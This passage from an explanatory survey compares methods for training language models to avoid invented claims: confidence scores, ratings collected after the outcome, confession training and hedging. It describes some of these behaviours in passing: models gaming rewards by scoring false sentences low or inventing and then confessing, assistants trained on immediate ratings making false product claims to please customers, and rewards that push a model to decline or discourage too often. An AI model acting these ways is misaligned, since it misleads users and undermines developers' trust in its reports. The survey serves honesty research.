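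Fine-tuning on the summaries alone made biographies more accurate than training for accuracy did. Band and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of less precise claims. This is some evidence that teaching a model to express doubt can replace invented details with vaguer true ones. But the test counts all true claims equally, so it doesn't measure how much useful information the biographies lost.

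*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a checker compares each sentence with retrieved evidence, and the model receives a higher reward when its score matches the checker's judgment. On biographies, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.101, compared with 0.200 for an earlier method that generates several answers and measures how well they agree. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster.

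The reward doesn't penalize a false sentence if its score is low, and the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. The model would still write the sentence about the invented walking trial, but ideally with a score of 0 or 1. That score would cover the whole sentence, so a reader couldn't tell whether the doubt was about the trial's existence or only its size. In principle, a model could get the maximum from this reward by writing false sentences and scoring them 0. Zhang and colleagues included a separate reward for informative answers and found no sign of the model doing this.

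### Rating advice after the outcome

Unlike these methods, Liang and colleagues' *RLHS* still uses satisfaction as the reward, but collects the rating later. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant, decides what to buy, and learns whether the product meets their requirement before comparing two conversations. A false claim that leads to a bad purchase should therefore lower the rating.

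The human study described earlier, which had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios, also tested this assistant. Satisfaction is scored from 1 to 5, and purchase value from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
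| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost as satisfied with the more honest assistant at first, and much more satisfied later. In one example with another model, the version trained on immediate ratings said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The version trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

The effect on false claims outside the store is less certain. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize invented answers, accuracy was 57 percent before training, 50 percent after training on immediate ratings and 58 percent after training on later ones. This is only indirect evidence, because recognizing invented answers is a different skill from avoiding them.

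The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that if the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's words, the assistant can't raise its reward by influencing those mistakes. In one test, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own much smaller model. Average purchase value fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings.

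This argument holds only if the simulator ignores the conversation when it predicts the outcome. If its prediction relied on the assistant's false claim that a television had 8K resolution, the simulated outcome would be good and the rating high. In the store, the product list shows whether the television has 8K resolution. The results of medical or career advice are much harder to predict, and a simulator might rely on the same false claims as the assistant.

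Some outcomes never become known. In the human study, people who did not buy anything learned no more about the products. If the assistant wrongly said that no television had 8K resolution, a customer who left the store would never discover the mistake. Rewards based on later outcomes could therefore make an assistant too discouraging, much as a large reward for declining to answer can make a model decline too often.

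People can miss an invented detail when the outcome is good, just as they can when the conclusion is correct. Someone who reads about the made-up walking trial may start walking, see their blood pressure fall and rate the advice highly.

### Rewarding confessions

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training models to follow their main answer with a confession, a separate report on their own conduct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession is independent of the reward for the main answer, and the trained models seldom failed to report misbehavior.

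Because the confession is scored separately from the main answer, the model loses no reward by admitting an error. If developers subtracted points from the main answer for every admitted invention, the model could avoid the penalty by denying the invention. But the main answer also keeps whatever reward it earned, so a model rewarded for an impressive but invented trial could go on inventing trials and admitting it afterward. The confession would help a developer find the problem, but would help a user only if the product displayed it.

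The two behaviors may still affect each other, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so the add-on can neither harm nor improve that answer.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used a simpler method. Its dataset has two conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. This teaches a model to admit errors when asked, but a reader who finds the walking trial convincing has little reason to ask.

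Asking a model for a separate report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied reports that a model was prompted to write along with its answer, without special training. The reports repeated the account in the prose.

Confessions also depend on the model recognizing that what it said was false. It can report a trial it knows it made up, but not a wrong date it has learned as fact. In the courtroom experiments, training for persuasion made the prosecutors worse at identifying their own inventions, so confessions might work least well in the models where they are most needed.

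### Agreement, accuracy and what users prefer

These signals differ in whether the reward requires the reader to agree or to end up right.

| Signal | Must the reader agree? | Must the reader end up right? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings or belief change | Yes | No |
| Scored confidence and three-way rewards | No | No, but the answer or its stated confidence must match the facts |
| Band and colleagues' reward | Only with the correct answer | Yes, on the question asked |
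| Ratings after the outcome | They must be satisfied | Only about what the outcome reveals |
| Confessions | No | No, but the model must admit its errors |

Band and colleagues' method comes closest to rewarding a model for making its reader accurate, but it scores only one question about each paragraph, so it doesn't penalize an invented detail that has no bearing on that question. Covering every detail would require many more questions with known answers, which is much the same work as checking every claim.

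A developer may hesitate to use any of these rewards if users prefer confident answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on answers to search questions. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, people answered more accurately, but they trusted the model's answer less and were less willing to act on it. A company that measured success by trust would count that as a loss despite the gain in accuracy.

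In the shopping study, real people were initially almost as satisfied with an assistant trained on later ratings as with one trained on immediate ratings, a difference of only 0.05 points. The gap was much larger among simulated customers. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave an average of 0.97 to a Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate ratings and 0.41 to one trained on later ratings. The human study used a different model, so the results aren't directly comparable, but simulated customers may exaggerate how much people dislike honest answers.

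The downside of hedging also depends on whether the model hedges the right statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged every wrong statement and no correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, nearly a third of them were on correct statements. Acceptance then fell by 16 points for the errors the AI had flagged and by 18 points for correct statements, though neither change was statistically significant.
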